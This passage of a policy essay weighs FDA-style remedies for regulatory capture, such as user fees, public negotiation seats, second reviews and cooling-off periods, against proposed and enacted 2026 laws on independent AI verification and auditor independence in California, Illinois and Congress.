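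$70 million ÷ 5 = $14 million.

A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue would pay almost 3% of it, so a flat fee would be hard on smaller companies.

The bigger difficulty is that so few companies would pay. Each would supply 17.5% of the center's $80 million budget, whereas one application fee is about 0.3% of what the FDA aims to raise in a year. If a developer could avoid the fee by declining testing, it could force the center to cut staff. The law would therefore have to require developers to pay whether or not they cooperated with testing.

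Drug companies agreed to pay fees because they needed the FDA's decision and wanted it sooner. AI developers can release a model without such a decision, so they might ask for something else in return for paying, such as more control over what the testers publish.

A fee on its own would therefore make the center depend on developers for money as well as access. A fee would make more sense after Congress had given the center a legal right to test models, like the European Commission's, and only if developers had no part in setting the center's goals. Until then, taxpayers could fund a much larger center for very little money.

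### Seats for the public in the fee talks

Ziaks, Schwartz and colleagues propose letting patients, consumers and other members of the public join the FDA's negotiations with industry, instead of meeting the agency separately. They also want the FDA to publish its responses to comments on the draft commitment letter. The law calls for monthly meetings with public groups during the talks, but the FDA held only six in more than a year of negotiations over PDUFA VII. According to Hayes, the four researchers accept that openness could cause delays but point out that closed talks have also run late.

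Extra seats might not bring much independence, because 83% of attendees at the last completed round of public meetings had industry ties. Ziaks and colleagues, who studied those meetings, suggest that the FDA help more people without such ties take part. In their data, only one organization that pays for health care registered in three rounds of renewal.

Insurers and public health programs might serve as a counterweight to drug companies, because they lose money on drugs that don't work. Medicare, for example, did more than the FDA to limit the use of aducanumab. But both also save money when an expensive drug that works comes to market later, so they couldn't represent patients.

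Taking part would be a lot of work. The PDUFA VIII talks ran to 127 sessions, which at two hours each is more than 250 hours, not counting preparation. A small consumer group might need public money to send someone, and that person would still face professional negotiators.

### Spreading out approvals and checking the rushed ones

A research brief from the Cato Institute describes two remedies that Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest for the rush of approvals in December and at the end of each month. Governments could require regulators to spread approvals more evenly. They could also set up a "holding tank," in which some drugs from busy periods get a second review before final approval.

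The brief values each of the estimated extra deaths at $885,000, a low figure, and so puts the cost of the rush at $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. That total is as rough as the estimate of deaths used to calculate it.

Monthly quotas could easily backfire, since regulators already rush at the end of each month. A second review avoids that problem but takes staff time and delays good drugs along with bad ones. The FDA could test whether second reviews are worthwhile by randomly choosing half of its December approvals, having different reviewers check them, and counting how often they changed the decision or the label. It could exempt drugs for deadly diseases that have no other treatment.

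### Giving some decisions to people outside the review

A reviewer who has spent years advising a company and then approved its drug may find it hard to conclude that the drug doesn't work. Herder proposes that a body independent of both the FDA and industry should design the follow-up studies for accelerated approvals and decide which uses of a drug have shown enough benefit to stay on the market.

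The FDA has used outsiders on a large scale before. A 1962 law required proof that drugs worked, and the agency decided to apply it to drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. At its request, the National Academy of Sciences organized 180 specialists into 30 panels. The program assessed more than 3,400 drugs but didn't finish until the early 1980s. The panels only made recommendations, so this is a precedent for outside advice more than for outside control. The approval of aducanumab showed that advice can count for little when senior officials disagree with it.

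Another option is a firewall inside the agency. When the FDA withdrew bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer, Commissioner Margaret Hamburg communicated with the agency's drug center about the case only through the formal hearing record, as she did with the drug's manufacturer. Officials remembered the process as extremely labor-intensive. The FDA couldn't do this for every drug, but it might be worthwhile when agency scientists strongly object to an approval.

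Herder would prefer automatic withdrawal if a company doesn't confirm a drug's benefit in time, as happens under similar programs in some other countries. This would spare officials another fight like the one over bevacizumab, but it could also remove a useful drug because of a bad trial. Gemtuzumab returned to the market in 2017 at a lower dose, after new trials showed that it helped patients live longer.

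### Cooling-off periods and better pay

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in both directions. Current rules at the FDA mostly limit whom former officials can contact, not where they can work. A waiting period before joining a drug company would fit the evidence best if it applied only to senior officials. Yang found signs of leniency among senior reviewers who later moved to industry, but not among junior ones, and a broad ban could discourage good recruits.

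A leading AI developer would put out about a dozen releases during a two-year wait, so a returning evaluator's knowledge could be badly out of date. The pool of qualified people is already small. Kalkar and colleagues suggest narrower rules that would exclude fewer of them. Nobody could evaluate a company in which they or a close relative held shares, and evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluated. American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. These rules wouldn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company or having friends there.

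Higher public pay would reduce the temptation to leave. It would also be expensive if it covered everyone. Woodcock said drug companies could pay FDA staff twice as much, and pay and benefits make up about 63% of the cost of the drug-review program, so matching industry would cost very roughly another

$1.76 billion × 0.63 ≈ $1.1 billion a year.

Raising pay only for senior reviewers would cost far less, but we can't tell from Yang's data whether it would make them stricter. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators might work better outside government, partly because it could avoid salary caps.

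Training more evaluators would ease the shortage and make evaluators more independent, because each one would depend less on knowing people at the leading companies. Kalkar and colleagues want a professional certificate based on practical tests. Where possible, examiners would include these tests in an evaluator's ordinary work without announcing them, in order to measure normal performance.

### The AI verification laws of 2026

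Better funding and stricter career rules don't help much if a developer can refuse to be evaluated. Two states, including Illinois, passed laws on independent checks in 2026, and members of Congress proposed a federal law. Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo the checks.

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 9, 2026 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |
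| Who must have a check | No one | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Very large developers of the most advanced models |
| How often | Not applicable | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | Every six months |
| Who approves the checkers | A state agency | The law names no approving body | The Commerce Department |

The California law creates an official status for independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would check AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria and application rules. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending organizations with serious conflicts of interest. Verification organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition removes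 the most direct conflict of interest, but an organization that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

These audits are voluntary, but companies may want them as evidence in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. That also gives companies a reason to look for an auditor likely to be lenient.

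The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft that went further and would have created a state commission, with seats for AI businesses, to set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission, but the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

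The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before its audits begin, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must write, publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these risks include contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the audit requirement as an "independent audit of compliance." This is narrower than a test of whether a model is safe, so a developer that carefully followed a weak plan might still pass.

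Unlike voluntary testers, auditors do have a right to all the material they reasonably need. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary from the developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest developer covered, these penalties are only about 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue.

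Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be "financially independent" of AI companies. However, each developer hires its own auditor, and the rule will do little to keep auditors independent if Illinois allows an auditor to earn much of its income from one developer. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. By Stigler's reasoning, established companies might welcome rules that burden new rivals, but the $500 million threshold exempts most of these rivals.

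The FRONTIER AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Organizations licensed through the Commerce Department would verify twice a year that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but they will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also calls for checks every six months. Verification organizations would get unredacted documents and access to staff. They could be sued only for willful misconduct, which would protect them from angry developers but also from people harmed by a careless audit. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so it could weaken Illinois's requirement before the first audit takes place.

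### An FDA for AI

Neither the California law nor the Illinois one requires developers to get an auditor's approval before releasing a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something closer to that in a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require testing eventually, but wanted to try out the methods first.

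A later Anthropic proposal seems to set a much higher threshold for government intervention. Kalkar and colleagues cite an October 2026 report that the company gave lawmakers a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk," such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people.

The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, so the FDA can refuse approval if the evidence is unclear. Under the draft bill as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, an evaluator would have to find the danger first, so a model with unclear results could presumably go on sale. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, putting the burden of proof on the developer seems safer, because withdrawing the model after an attack would be too late.

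Even so, drug review would be hard to copy for AI. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, while AI developers keep changing their models. At one release every two months, a review lasting 6 to 10 months would span three to five releases. A regulator could require a new review only for major changes, but developers would then have a reason to call their changes minor. Many AI tests also lack good evidence that they measure what they are meant to. An agency that relied on them could block useful models and approve dangerous ones.

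Approval power would solve the access problem, since a developer that withheld a model couldn't sell it. It would also give developers much more reason to capture the regulator. Established developers could press for expensive tests that new rivals couldn't afford. They might have an advantage even without doing so. Carpenter's work on the FDA suggests that a cautious agency will tend to be quicker to approve products from companies it knows well.

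### Who checks the licensing body

Licensing private evaluators has a similar weakness, because a developer could try to influence the licensing body instead of each evaluator. The FRONTIER AI Act would put that body in the Commerce Department, which also houses the American testing center, so an administration friendly to developers could license lenient evaluators or drop strict ones.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body recheck a random sample of evaluations, plus high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. Random checks are a good safeguard because evaluators couldn't predict which reports the body would recheck. But the people rechecking would need the same rare expertise as the evaluators, and many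 would probably have worked with the same few companies.

Connecticut may be a good place to try some of this. A law it passed in May 2026 sets up a pilot program with up to five verification organizations. The state could assign evaluators to some companies at random, let others choose their own, and have a separate team repeat a sample of the tests. If the evaluators chosen by companies missed more problems, lawmakers would have direct evidence that it matters who picks the evaluator.
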